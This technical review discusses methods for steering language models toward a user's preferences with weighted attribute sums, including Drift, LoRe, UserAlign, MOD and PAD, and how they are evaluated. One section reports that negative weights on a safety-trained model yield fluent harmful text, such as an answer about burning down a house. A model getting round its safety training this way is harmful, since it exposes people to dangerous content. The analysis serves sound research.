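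Using absolute labels is a different method from regression on gaps. Suppose two answers about the Civil War have concise scores of −9 and −10, two answers about bread have scores of 4 and 3, and the user prefers the more concise answer both times. The gap is 1 in both pairs, so the choices agree perfectly. With absolute labels, −9 counts as a win and 3 as a loss, even though 3 is the higher score. The pattern is hard to see because the scores differ far more between topics than between the two answers in a pair.

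Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to preferences being relative, since an answer that wins one comparison might lose another. This is a good argument for using gaps, but logistic regression can use them too, so the experiment doesn't show whether Drift's plain sum is better than logistic regression on the same gaps. A fair test would choose the regression's penalty by cross-validation, trying several strengths and keeping the one that best predicts choices left out of the fit. With very few choices, the best penalty might be so strong that the regression would nearly reproduce Drift's weights. With more choices, the regression could begin to correct for overlap.

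### Asking a model to rate each attribute

Kim and colleagues attribute the version with absolute labels to Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, but Go and colleagues fitted their regression to differences between paired answers. They used 13 named features, including factuality, readability and enough detail, plus the length of the answer. GPT-3.5 or the smaller Flan-T5 rated each answer from 1 to 10 on every named feature. Go and colleagues rescaled each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, which removes the scale problem described above, and chose the penalty by cross-validation.

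They pooled choices from many people, so their weights describe an average user, but the same calculation would work for one person who made enough choices. Two models fitted to separate samples agreed consistently once each sample had more than about 500 comparisons. That is far fewer than a conventional reward model needed, but far more than most individuals will provide.

The features overlapped, and most correlations between them were positive. With Flan-T5 as the rater, "easy to understand" got a weight of +0.124 and "readability" got −0.120, though the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. With GPT-3.5, both weights were positive, so the negative weight from Flan-T5 doesn't show that people dislike readable answers. Answers selected with the six most important features beat the model's ordinary answers 75% of the time, compared with 74% for all 14 features, a difference well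 within the margin of error.

Asking for a rating has an advantage over Drift's log-ratios because the question can define the attribute directly. For example, Go and colleagues asked whether a reply was "easy to read and not too technical for the original poster". When they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase all the attribute descriptions, the win rate fell only from 74% to 72%, a difference within the margin of error.

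The disadvantage of a rating is that it applies to a finished answer. Go and colleagues used their model to pick the best of up to 256 candidates, but the model gives no direct way to choose the next token. A log-ratio is a sum of contributions from each token, so Drift can use it both to estimate the weights and to steer the text.

### Learning the dimensions from other people

Named attributes can describe only the preferences that someone thought to include. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead learn the dimensions from other users' choices. In their experiments, a frozen reward model turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and a trainable matrix turns these into B basis rewards. They choose B, between 2 and 50, by cross-validation. They train the matrix and the training users' weights together so that the weighted rewards fit the recorded choices. For a new user,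 they keep the matrix fixed and fit only the B weights.

This fit keeps the logistic function and adds up its logarithm over all pairs, so it avoids the error in Drift's derivation and accounts for overlap between dimensions. Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on 643 PRISM participants, then fitted weights for another 643 from an average of fewer than four choices each, and correctly predicted 71% of these people's other choices. So few choices can be enough because the shared matrix already captures the main ways in which people differ. However, LoRe needs choices from other people before it can serve a new user, whereas Drift works for the first user. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on only 20 people, but with at least 100 choices from each.

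LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A user who dislikes brevity can't have a weight of −0.5 for "concise", so the dislike has to appear as a positive weight on another dimension that favours long answers. LoRe can also represent indifference in a way that Drift can't, because equal weights on two opposite dimensions roughly cancel out.

The main loss is interpretability. The dimensions have no names, so nobody can tell Ana what her third weight means, and a developer can't add a dimension by writing a new adjective. Steering also requires more training, because Bose and colleagues suggest combining LoRe with methods such as MOD, which need a trained language model for every basis reward. Their experiments test only whether the weights predict choices.

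Changing how a reward model is trained may make its learned dimensions easier to interpret. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that combine several small scoring components called experts, using weights that depend on the prompt. With conventional training, the model weighted the experts almost equally for every prompt, and the experts' gaps had an average correlation of 0.59. Wang and colleagues then added penalties for using many experts at once and for correlation between the experts' gaps, and a term that kept all the experts in use. The average correlation fell to 0.01.

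The experts also became easier to name. Among the 50 prompts that relied most on a given expert, 85% now belonged to a single category, such as cooking or fiction, compared with 61% before. Overall accuracy was two to three points lower than for the conventional versions. When Wang and colleagues adapted the models to new preferences with 50 examples, accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the penalties and by 9.6 without them. Part of that difference could come from the models' starting accuracies, which these gains don't show. Still, the result suggests that overlapping dimensions make it harder to fit a person's weights, even when the dimensions are learned from data. The categories in the first experiment were topics, and it isn't clear that styles would separate as neatly.

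### Choosing which answers to compare

Drift and LoRe use whatever choices a person has already made. If every direct answer the person saw was also concise, no method can determine which quality they liked. A pair that includes a direct but long answer would help distinguish the two. Kim and colleagues suggest that the variance of each attribute's gaps could guide the collection of new choices, though they don't develop the idea.

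*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, a method that chooses which answers the user compares. It generates 20 answers to the user's question and describes each one by 64 numbers from a text-embedding model. At each step, the user compares the answer that currently looks best with the rival that could beat it by the most under any weight vector still compatible with the user's earlier choices. UserAlign then discards every vector inconsistent with the new choice, and stops when no remaining vector gives a rival more than a small advantage.

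Five comparisons are far too few to estimate 64 weights, but UserAlign only has to find the best of 20 answers. Four yes-or-no choices can distinguish at most 16 answers, and five at most 32, so even a perfect method might need five comparisons.

This speed depends on assuming that every choice is free of error. Without that assumption, Pădurean and colleagues' method needed many more comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people sometimes pick the answer they like slightly less, and one such slip would permanently rule out their true weights. Pădurean and colleagues argue that preferences are usually clear and stable within a short session. If contradictory choices rule out every weight vector, the software uses the one that fits them best overall.

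A study tested UserAlign with 960 people recruited online. For questions about food, participants choosing by their own tastes preferred the selected answer to the model's default answer 79% of the time after five comparisons and 86% after ten. When the software chose the pairs to compare at random, the figures were 73% and 77%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the six-point difference after five comparisons could easily be chance.

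UserAlign needs no data from other people, but it treats each question separately, so the user has to start again with the next one. The embedding dimensions it uses have no names, but the method can also use named features. Pădurean and colleagues simulated a version with just two, how spicy a dish is and how plant-based it is. A system could therefore choose pairs in the same way using Drift's attributes, and keep the resulting weights for later questions.

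### Letting users set the weights

The simplest alternative is to give users a slider for each attribute. MOD and Language Model Arithmetic both accept weights in this form. Sliders need no recorded choices and involve no statistical error, and users can see and change the exact weights the system uses for them.

It is hard to know what weights to enter. Both Bose et al. and Kim et al. doubt that people can specify their preferences precisely. As a rough check, Kim et al. gave GPT-4 Turbo the PRISM participants' descriptions of themselves and of what they wanted from a language model. It correctly predicted about 57% of their choices, only a little better than chance. This is weak evidence about how well people can set weights, because the participants never set any and the model had to infer their preferences from the descriptions.

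A weight of 0.8 also has no fixed effect, because the result depends on the wording of the attribute prompt and how strongly the model responds to it. Users would have to try a setting to see what it does. Sliders can also cause double counting. Someone who turns up both "direct" and "concise" may get much shorter answers than they wanted, though they can see this and turn one down. Drift's weights belong to named attributes, so it could show users its estimates and let them make the same kind of correction.

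## Theory: when a weighted sum cannot describe the user or the text

If how much a user likes one attribute depends on another, no weight vector can describe their preferences, even with a perfect estimation method. A weighted sum can also fail because of the model, if steering it towards two attributes at once doesn't produce the sum of their separate effects. Either problem can occur without the other, so a user whose preferences are additive may still get bad text.

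### A user who likes jokes only in short answers

Suppose a third user, Chloe, values four kinds of answer as follows:

| | Plain | Humorous | Effect of humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Short | 1 | 3 | +2 |

A joke spoils a long explanation for Chloe but improves a short one. Her weight for humour has to be a single number, so it will be wrong for at least one length. The least-squares additive fit averages the effects, which gives +0.5 for humour and +2.5 for brevity. The plain and humorous long answers then score −0.75 and −0.25, and the short ones 1.75 and 2.25. This ranks the short answers correctly but reverses the long ones. A negative weight for humour would correct the long answers but reverse the short ones, where the mistake matters more to her.

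Collecting more choices doesn't solve this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Chloe picks the plain answer 73% of the time when both answers are long, and the humorous one 88% of the time when both are short. If she makes equally large numbers of both choices, logistic regression gives a humour weight of 0.30. This predicts that she will pick the humorous answer 57% of the time at any length, as if she mildly liked humour. When she asks a question that needs a long answer, the software will add jokes she dislikes.

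### Preferential independence

Multi-attribute utility theory studies when we can add up the values of separate attributes. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) presented its methods for practical use. The central condition is preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if a person's ranking of options that differ only in that group stays the same whatever the fixed values of the others (Keeney, 1976, *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*). Chloe's preferences violate this condition, because her ranking of plain and humorous answers reverses depending on the answer's length. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give another example, diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish.

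The condition applies to groups of attributes as well as single ones. Suppose Ben always likes more humour and more technical detail, but he would give up a joke for extra detail in a short answer and give up detail for a joke in a long one. Humour and technical detail each meet the condition alone but fail it as a pair, because the trade-off between them depends on length.

Debreu (1960), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, proved that if at least three attributes matter to a person and every group of attributes is preferentially independent, an additive value function exists. The person then ranks answer x at least as high as answer y exactly when

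v₁(x₁) + … + v_n(x_n) ≥ v₁(y₁) + … + v_n(y_n)

The proof also assumes that preferences are complete, consistent and continuous. With only two attributes, the theorem requires both independence and a further consistency requirement called the Thomsen condition.

Forty attributes form about a trillion groups, but we don't have to check every group for independence. Keeney describes a theorem by Gorman, which shows that if two overlapping groups are independent, so are their union, their intersection and the parts they don't share. It is therefore enough to check a chain of 39 overlapping pairs (humorous and concise, concise and formal, and so on). Each check is still demanding, because the trade-off within a pair must stay the same at every setting of the other 38 attributes.

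A developer could also test directly whether any additive function fits a user's recorded choices. Each choice gives an inequality between two sums, and Bouyssou and Pirlot explain how to use linear programming to check whether all the inequalities can hold at once. But a single careless choice can make them contradictory, so a failed test doesn't prove that attributes interact.

An additive value function is more flexible than a weight vector, because each v_i can have any shape. Someone who wants a little humour but not a lot may have additive preferences, yet no constant weight for humour can describe them. In one decision-analysis project described in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), teams chose a linear, concave, convex or S-shaped curve for each attribute.

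Steering depends on both how a user ranks answers and how strongly they prefer one to another. Suppose a user values a plain long answer at 1, a humorous long one at 2, a plain short one at 3 and a humorous short one at 6. Preferential independence holds here, and the logarithms of these values are additive and preserve the ranking. But the KL-penalised objective uses the average reward, so replacing the values with their logarithms changes which policy is best.

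Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) gives a stricter condition for this case, based on gambles. For two attributes, we can compare two coin tosses. One gives either the humorous short answer or the plain long one, and the other gives either the plain short answer or the humorous long one. Both offer a 50% chance of humour and a 50% chance of brevity, so someone with additive rewards would value them equally. They are worth 3.5 and 2.5 on average to this user, and 1.5 and 0 to Chloe, so neither person's rewards are additive.

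### When the model's response doesn't add up

To measure the same problem in a model, choose some property of its output and call it s. Let s(0) be its value without steering, s(a) and s(b) its values when we push one attribute, and s(a,b) its value when we push both. The interaction is

s(a,b) − s(a) − s(b) + s(0)

It is zero if the effects are additive. For Chloe's values, the same formula gives 3 − 1 − (−1) + 0 = 3.

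Suppose an unsteered answer has 200 words, "concise" alone cuts it to 100, and "direct" alone cuts it to 130. Adding the two reductions, 100 and 70 words, predicts an answer of 30 words. If the actual answer with both attributes has 90 words, the interaction is 90 − 100 − 130 + 200 = 60 words. The attributes overlap because both remove some of the same padding, which the model can remove only once. The table gives two more invented cases.

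| Attributes and measure | No push | First only | Second only | Both | Sum predicts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and direct: length in words | 200 | 100 | 130 | 90 | 30 | +60 |
| Humorous and formal: humour rating out of 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Humorous and old-fashioned English: coherence score | 95 | 90 | 88 | 55 | 83 | −28 |

In the second case, formality cancels most of the humour. "Formal" alone lowers the rating by 1, which the sum already includes, so the interaction is the extra loss of 3. In the third case, the text stays coherent when the model is pushed towards either attribute alone, but not towards both. Experiments with steering vectors have measured this kind of interference.

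The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure the effect. If a 200-word answer shrank to 65 words when made both concise and direct, "concise" would halve the length and "direct" would cut it by 35%, whether or not the other was present. Adding the separate reductions of 100 and 70 words would predict a 30-word answer, so the interaction would be 35 words. On the logarithm of length, the interaction would be zero.

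Interactions can appear in the probabilities even when the attributes' effects on the logits add exactly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of opening with a joke, and each of two attributes adds 1 to the joke's logit. Either one alone raises the chance to 23%. Adding the two 13-point increases would give 36%, but the chance with both attributes is 45%.

With small pushes, the error nearly disappears. If each attribute adds only 0.1, the predicted and actual chances both round to 11.9%. In general, if s changes smoothly, halving two small pushes roughly halves their separate effects and quarters their interaction. This is the best theoretical argument for adding effects, but Drift's pushes aren't especially small. If its seven attributes had equal weights, each would have a coefficient p_i/β of 0.76, where 1 is the full effect of an attribute prompt, and all seven would act at once.

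### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose a model can give three answers, which we score for technical detail and humour. A dry lecture scores (1, 0), a pure joke scores (0, 1), and a light-hearted explanation scores (0.4, 0.4). The explanation is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other answer is better on one attribute without being worse on the other. Yet no positive weights select it. If the weights are w for technical detail and 1 − w for humour, the lecture's weighted score is w, the joke's is 1 − w, and the explanation's is always 0.4. Either w or 1 − w must be at least 0.5, so the lecture or the joke always scores higher than the explanation.

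On a graph of the scores, the explanation lies in a dent, or non-convex part, of the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal answers. If the explanation scored (0.6, 0.6), the front would bulge outwards there, and the explanation would have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. *ParetoHqD* (2025) warns that language-model alignment may involve fronts that curve inwards throughout, where only the two endpoints maximise a weighted sum.

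The dent matters only to users who prefer the explanation. A user whose reward is a weighted sum prefers the lecture or the joke, and loses nothing. But a user who wants some of both might value each answer by the lower of its two scores. The lecture and the joke are then worth 0 and the explanation 0.4, so the weighted sum misses the best answer for this user.

Choosing between the lecture and the joke by coin toss gives an average of 0.5 on each attribute, which is higher than the explanation scores. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proves that when policies can randomise, the set of achievable averages is convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail when policies must be deterministic. Even with randomisation, the theorem is of little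 help to a user who asks one question, because they get either the lecture or the joke.

Lu and colleagues also found the result hard to use in practice, because almost all weights select an extreme. In the example, any w above 0.5 selects the lecture and any w below 0.5 selects the joke. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two is equally good, so the weights can't specify which mixture the user wants. They therefore add a strongly concave term to the reward, which makes the best policy change gradually with the weights.

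The KL penalty keeps some probability on answers that do not maximise the weighted reward. If the three answers are equally likely in the base model and the weights are equal, a β of 0.5 gives the lecture and the joke a probability of 35% each and the explanation 29%. With β = 0.05, the explanation's probability falls to 6%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that as the penalty shrinks, the policy concentrates on whatever maximises the weighted reward. A larger penalty may move the policy further from the original objective, as *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) notes for the related method of Lu and colleagues.

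Even with β = 0.5, steering makes the explanation less likely than its initial 33%. The penalty can preserve a compromise that is already the most likely answer under the base model, but in this example it doesn't promote one. The explanation remains the most likely answer only if the base model made it at least 1.22 times as likely as each of the others. A good base model may well give balanced answers that advantage, so the problem may be milder in practice than the geometry suggests.

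A poor trade-off between attributes can have causes other than a dent in the Pareto front. Shi and colleagues found that MOD balanced harmlessness and humour less well than a retrained model did. Both methods are designed to maximise the same weighted reward, so the limits of weighted sums can't explain the gap. It more likely comes from errors in the separately trained models or in combining them one token at a time.

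Other formulas can select answers that no weighted sum would pick. Tchebycheff scalarisation measures how far an answer falls short of the best possible score on each attribute, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and picks the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, that largest shortfall is 0.5 for both the lecture and the joke and 0.3 for the explanation, so the method picks the explanation. Qiu and colleagues proved that it can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, even without randomising. However, because it uses a maximum instead of a sum, the attributes no longer contribute separate terms to the logits.

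Non-linear objectives can also be hard to optimise. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocation problems, a smoothed Tchebycheff formula worked better than weighted sums when the Pareto front had non-convex regions, but it worked less well when the front also had gaps. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports failures with several non-linear objectives, including one whose estimates were too noisy for the training algorithm to control.

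### What interaction terms would cost

The direct way to serve Chloe is to add a term for each pair of attributes:

r = Σ p_i r_i + Σ q_ij r_ij

Here q_ij is the user's weight for the interaction between attributes i and j. For steering, r_ij should be a sum over tokens, as the attribute log-ratios are. The product r_i · r_j isn't, but we can get a suitable term by prompting the model for both attributes at once and applying the interaction formula to log-probabilities:

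r_ij = log π_ij − log π_i − log π_j + log π₀

Forty attributes form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, so adding a weight for each pair would give each user 820 weights instead of 40. Scoring fifty preference pairs would take 82,100 passes through the small model instead of 4,100. If the software kept seven attributes for generation, their 21 attribute pairs would raise the number of small-model passes per token from 8 to 29.

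The shortage of data is a bigger problem. Suppose Chloe makes 20 choices between a plain and a humorous answer, half with long answers and half with short ones. The standard error of her estimated interaction would be about 1.2. Her true interaction of 3 would probably be distinguishable from zero, but an interaction of 1 would not. Those 20 choices would inform only one of the 780 terms, and the average PRISM participant made only about 20 choices in total.

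Most pairs of attributes may not need a term. Bacchus and Grove (1995) represented a form of independence between attributes as a graph, and the graph determines how the utility function splits into a sum of smaller functions. If humour interacts only with length and formality, a model could include those two pairs and leave out the other 778. Someone still has to identify which pairs interact, perhaps from many users' choices.

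Keeney's work suggests an even cheaper option. Under certain independence conditions, the utility function must be either additive or multiplicative. For two attributes, the multiplicative form is

u = u₁ + u₂ + k · u₁ · u₂

The same constant k covers all the interactions, so the model needs only one extra number. But the conditions allow one attribute to change the strength of the preference for another, not its direction, so they don't hold for Chloe, who likes humour in short answers and dislikes it in long ones.

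The one-at-a-time search by Yu and colleagues captures interactions without separate terms, because it tests attributes together in one prompt. It needs at most 40 tests for each attribute added. The search could work for Chloe. If it starts from a plain long answer, "humorous" lowers the value by 1 and "concise" raises it by 1, so it picks "concise". Adding "humorous" then raises the value by 2. The search could miss two attributes that help only in combination, and Yu and colleagues' guarantee depends on a measure of how much the attributes interact.

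### The case for keeping the sum

With only a few dozen choices per user, the bias from using a plain sum may be smaller than the error from estimating hundreds of interactions. A sum is also easier to understand, and Bouyssou and Pirlot argue that a simple model can be an advantage given the limits of human cognition. But they warn against setting weights by asking which attribute is "more important", because a weight's meaning depends on the scale of its attribute.

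Developers can remove some interactions by redefining the attributes. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many decision theorists blame failures of independence on badly structured attributes. If the library included an attribute "witty one-liner", which applied only to short humorous answers, the weights −1 for humorous, +1 for short and +3 for witty one-liner would reproduce Chloe's values exactly. This adds only one weight, but a developer has to anticipate the combination.

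A sum can also work well over a limited range of answers. If Chloe's assistant nearly always writes short answers, her choices will give humour a weight close to 2, which is right for almost everything she reads. That weight is wrong when she asks for a long explanation. Preferences that change with the prompt can cause similar errors even when length doesn't change.

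## Experiments with simulated users

The obvious way to test steering is to show users steered text next to ordinary text and ask which they prefer. Their recorded choices can't replace this test, because they concern old answers rather than the ones the software has just written. Kim and colleagues are a little too pessimistic in considering it practically impossible to bring the original annotators back to judge the new answers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and paid them £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in all. But a developer comparing five methods at four steering strengths can't do this for all 20 versions.

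Researchers often simulate the user. In the main experiments on Drift, the user is a language model playing a character. In the main experiments on MOD, the user is a list of weights, and reward models score the text.

### The Perspective dataset

Kim and colleagues took ten personas, including a seasoned construction and engineering consultant, from Multifacet, a collection whose personas combine traits along several dimensions. For each persona, they gathered related questions with three answers each and had GPT-4 Turbo score the answers with the persona as its system prompt. Each preference pair consists of a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer to the same question. The dataset, Perspective, has about 7,600 pairs per persona, compared with about 20 per person in PRISM. Some pairs probably contain little information about the persona. In one published example, the simulated construction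 consultant gives scores of 5 and 4 to two answers about a line of Python code.

With this much data, Kim and colleagues could train a separate "gold reward model" on each persona's full set of choices and use it to judge new text. The 8-billion-parameter version predicts more than 85% of held-out choices, so it gets up to one in seven wrong. If these errors were random, they would make a good method look worse than it is, and a true win rate of 66% would appear as about 61%. But reward models also make systematic errors, which could favour a particular method. Kim and colleagues also used a second judge, a GPT model that read the persona description.

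### Predicting a persona's choices

Kim and colleagues first tested whether Drift's weights predict held-out choices. They compared Drift with ordinary reward models, built from a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and trained on the same 10 to 500 pairs. With fewer than 500 pairs, the reward models were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Drift was more accurate with 50 pairs than the reward models were with 500, and its results varied less.

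Drift's accuracy rose sharply up to 100 pairs and then levelled off. More pairs reduce the random error in the weights, but they don't add missing attributes to the library, correct for overlapping attributes or add interactions between attributes. Any of these three limitations could explain why the gold models are more accurate. Perspective has enough pairs to distinguish between these explanations. A developer could fit logistic regression to Drift's 41 attribute scores using thousands of pairs, add the 820 interaction terms, and see how much each step improves the predictions.

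The choice of attributes mattered a lot. Kim and colleagues also ran Drift's calculation with the five attributes of HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Although these scores come from data collected for the purpose, they predicted the personas' choices less well than Drift's prompt-based scores. Cutting Drift's attributes from 40 to the ten with the largest weights reduced accuracy only slightly, and even five did better than HelpSteer2's five. This suggests that having attributes that fit the user matters more than measuring each one precisely. Dropping attributes reduced accuracy slightly more for PRISM's real users, and Kim and colleagues suggest that real preferences are more complex than those of synthetic personas.

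### Steering text towards a persona

Kim and colleagues then generated text using 100 pairs per persona and compared it with unsteered text from the same model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Method | Llama 8B, gold model | Llama 8B, GPT judge | Gemma 9B, gold model | Gemma 9B, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 48 | 45 | 47 | 46 |
| DPO | 53 | 52 | 52 | 51 |
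| DPA | 55 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| ARGS | 51 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Best of 10 | 53 | 54 | 52 | 53 |
| Drift | 61 | 63 | 62 | 63 |

PPO trains the language model against a reward model, and DPO trains it directly on the pairs. DPA trains a model to follow weights on the HelpSteer2 attributes, and Kim and colleagues set those weights using Drift's estimates. ARGS uses a reward model to rescore candidate tokens, while best-of-10 uses one to choose among ten finished answers.

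Drift's lead is clear and consistent across both models and both judges, though unsteered text still won almost two comparisons in five. The source of the lead is less clear, because PPO, ARGS and best-of-10 all depended on reward models that were trained on 100 pairs and could barely predict the persona's choices. Their poor results therefore largely repeat the earlier finding about prediction. Running best-of-10 with Drift's own scores would have shown how much the token-by-token steering adds. A system prompt listing the persona's seven strongest attributes would have been another useful baseline.

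Kim and colleagues also gave the labeller and the GPT judge the same persona description, so that they could repeat the evaluation under the same criteria. The results show that Drift can recover GPT-4's reading of a short description from GPT-4's choices. Real people don't base their choices on a description, and their choices may depend on things they have never put into words.

The persona descriptions favour Drift because they are assembled from traits, which are what Drift looks for. GPT-4 probably rewards a listed trait almost anywhere it appears. Chloe's dislike of jokes in long answers would affect the labels only if someone had written it into her persona. Drift's success on Perspective is therefore weak evidence that weighted sums describe people. Yu and colleagues later used real people's choices from PRISM to compare Drift with their own method.

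### Users who are only weights

In the MOD experiments, preferences are additive by construction. Shi and colleagues pick a set of weights, generate text, and score it with one reward model per objective. This tests whether combining models gives good text for users with additive preferences, but it can't show whether people's preferences are additive.

In the first experiment, they trained two copies of LLaMA2-7B to summarise Reddit posts, one for quality and one for faithfulness to the post. They then tried 11 weightings, from all quality to all faithfulness. For the same score on one objective, MOD usually scored higher on the other than parameter merging or models retrained for each weighting.

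A second experiment used helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as objectives. MOD beat merging for every pair of objectives, but retraining did better than MOD when balancing harmlessness and humour. The humour measure may partly explain this. Shi and colleagues use a public classifier that, according to *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations, so a short refusal might score well on both harmlessness and humour. The model trained only for harmlessness does score 0.61 on humour, compared with −0.44 for the model trained only for helpfulness. A retrained model could learn to exploit this overlap directly.

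The 12.8% gain over merging comes from giving all three objectives equal weight:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness only | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained for harmlessness only | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Trained for humour only | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Merged parameters | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

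The percentage gain comes from the ratio of 0.44 to 0.39, but it means little because rewards have no natural zero. Adding 1 to every score would leave all preferences between answers unchanged but shrink the gain to 3.6%. Merging did better than MOD at three of the ten mixed weightings that Shi and colleagues tried, all with a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness.

The humour model alone has a higher average than either method of combining models, and for each of the ten mixtures, one of the three single-objective models earns more weighted reward than MOD or merging does. This resembles the earlier example in which any weighting selected either the lecture or the joke. It doesn't contradict MOD's theory, because MOD is designed to balance high reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the humour model may have moved much further. Shi and colleagues couldn't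 check this because MOD picks the top token at each step, which leaves no distribution from which to measure the KL divergence. Many users would probably still prefer MOD's answers, which score above zero on all three objectives, but the weighted sum doesn't capture a preference for that balance.

Shi and colleagues also used the same reward models for training and scoring, so the scores would have risen even if the trained models had learned to exploit errors in those reward models. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone are not a complete argument for a method, and they provide sample answers for inspection.

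### Negative weights and combined skills

Shi and colleagues tested negative weights with a model trained to be helpful and another trained to be safe. The two weights always add up to 1, so a weight of −1 on the safe model means a weight of 2 on the helpful one:

| Weight on safe | Harmlessness score | Change from the row above | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.26 | – | 7.28 |
| −1 | −11.96 | −3.70 | 7.45 |
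| −2 | −13.47 | −1.51 | 8.59 |
| −3 | −13.78 | −0.31 | 8.68 |
| −4 | −14.88 | −1.10 | 7.49 |

The answers become more harmful at every step, but the first step has by far the largest effect, so a weight of −4 is much less than four times as effective as a weight of −1. Parameter merging broke down at safety weights of −2 and below, and at −4 it only repeated the word "Start". At the same setting, MOD gave a fluent and enthusiastic answer to a question about burning down a house. Negative weights on logits work, but they also let anyone who controls the weights make a safety-trained model produce harmful text.

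Shi and colleagues also combined three models from the Tülu 2 family, trained respectively for coding, safety and general answer quality. With equal weights, the combination scored 55.7 on a reasoning benchmark, while none of the three scored above 49.4 alone. On a coding benchmark, it scored 22.0, lower than all three (41.7, 26.2 and 27.4). Both results fall outside the range of the separate models' scores, so a weighted average of those scores would have predicted them badly. Putting 75% of the weight on the coding model raised the combination's coding score to 45.1, slightly above that model's own score.

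### PAD

*PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces MOD's separately trained models with a single reward model that takes a description of the user's preferences as input, such as "expert and comprehensive". Training has two stages. In the first, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B learns features that score each token of an answer, with all features weighted equally. In the second, those features stay fixed while an extra layer learns to turn the description into weights on them.

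At each step, the base model proposes its ten most probable tokens. PAD adds the weighted features to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. Its score is therefore also a weighted sum, but the features have no names, and the weights come from the whole description at once. The weights for "concise and humorous" don't have to equal the sum of the weights for each attribute, so PAD could in principle capture some interactions between attributes. The same reward model can steer different base models. PAD roughly doubles generation time and memory use.

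Chen and colleagues asked for answers that were helpful, harmless and humorous at once, using a set of prompts from Jang and colleagues. GPT-4 compared each method with the unsteered model, and the table shows the results.

| Method | Average reward | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.32 | – |
| Prompting | 0.18 | 76% |
| Merging, as in Rame and colleagues | 0.63 | 59% |
| Merging, as in Jang and colleagues | −0.09 | 81% |
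| MOD | 0.74 | 74% |
| PAD | 0.85 | 78% |

PAD earned the highest reward here, but GPT-4 preferred it only slightly more often than plain prompting. PAD's headline win rate of 84% comes from steering towards one attribute at a time. Steering towards all three at once halved its humour reward, from 1.50 to 0.75. On a second set of prompts, from HelpSteer2, GPT-4 judged the jointly steered answers more helpful than unsteered ones in only 43% of comparisons. The base model in these tests was also fairly weak. An instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B earned an average reward of 1.21 on these prompts without steering.

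The reward scores and GPT-4's win rates conflict badly. Jang and colleagues' merging has the lowest reward in the table and the highest win rate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge such inconsistencies and say that reward models can occasionally be unreliable. GPT-4 isn't obviously more reliable. In one example, a user planning a trip to Okinawa wanted a preliminary, concise and factual answer. PAD's answer was about as long as the one produced by prompting, and GPT-4 preferred PAD's for being richer and more detailed.

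Chen and colleagues also tested three attributes that PAD hadn't seen in training (expert, informative and creative), each paired with an opposite. PAD had a higher win rate than prompting for all eight combinations. However, GPT-4 was the only judge, and its verdict on Okinawa raises doubts about how well it judges conciseness, which half of the combinations included.

### Newer comparisons

*UniARM* (2026) uses the helpful, harmless and humorous task to test another method that steers a model with a single reward model. A 7-billion-parameter model guides one with 13 billion parameters. The region under UniARM's trade-off surface was 5.4% larger than the region under PARM's. PARM was the best earlier method in the comparison, which did not include MOD.

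Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) report a worse result for MOD in *Swiss-Knife*. They tested six methods on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with seven weightings and 120 prompts. A language model rated the answers for quality, honesty and safety, and the researchers combined the ratings using a harmonic mean. MOD scored lowest, at 0.47, compared with 0.75 for the unsteered model, and refused 67% of the prompts.

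The weighted sum probably didn't cause MOD's low scores. With all the weight on helpfulness, MOD runs only the helpfulness model, and it scored just 0.49. Merging should also reduce to the helpfulness model at that setting, but it scored 0.69. Either the two methods used different trained models or they generated text differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate how they combine objectives.

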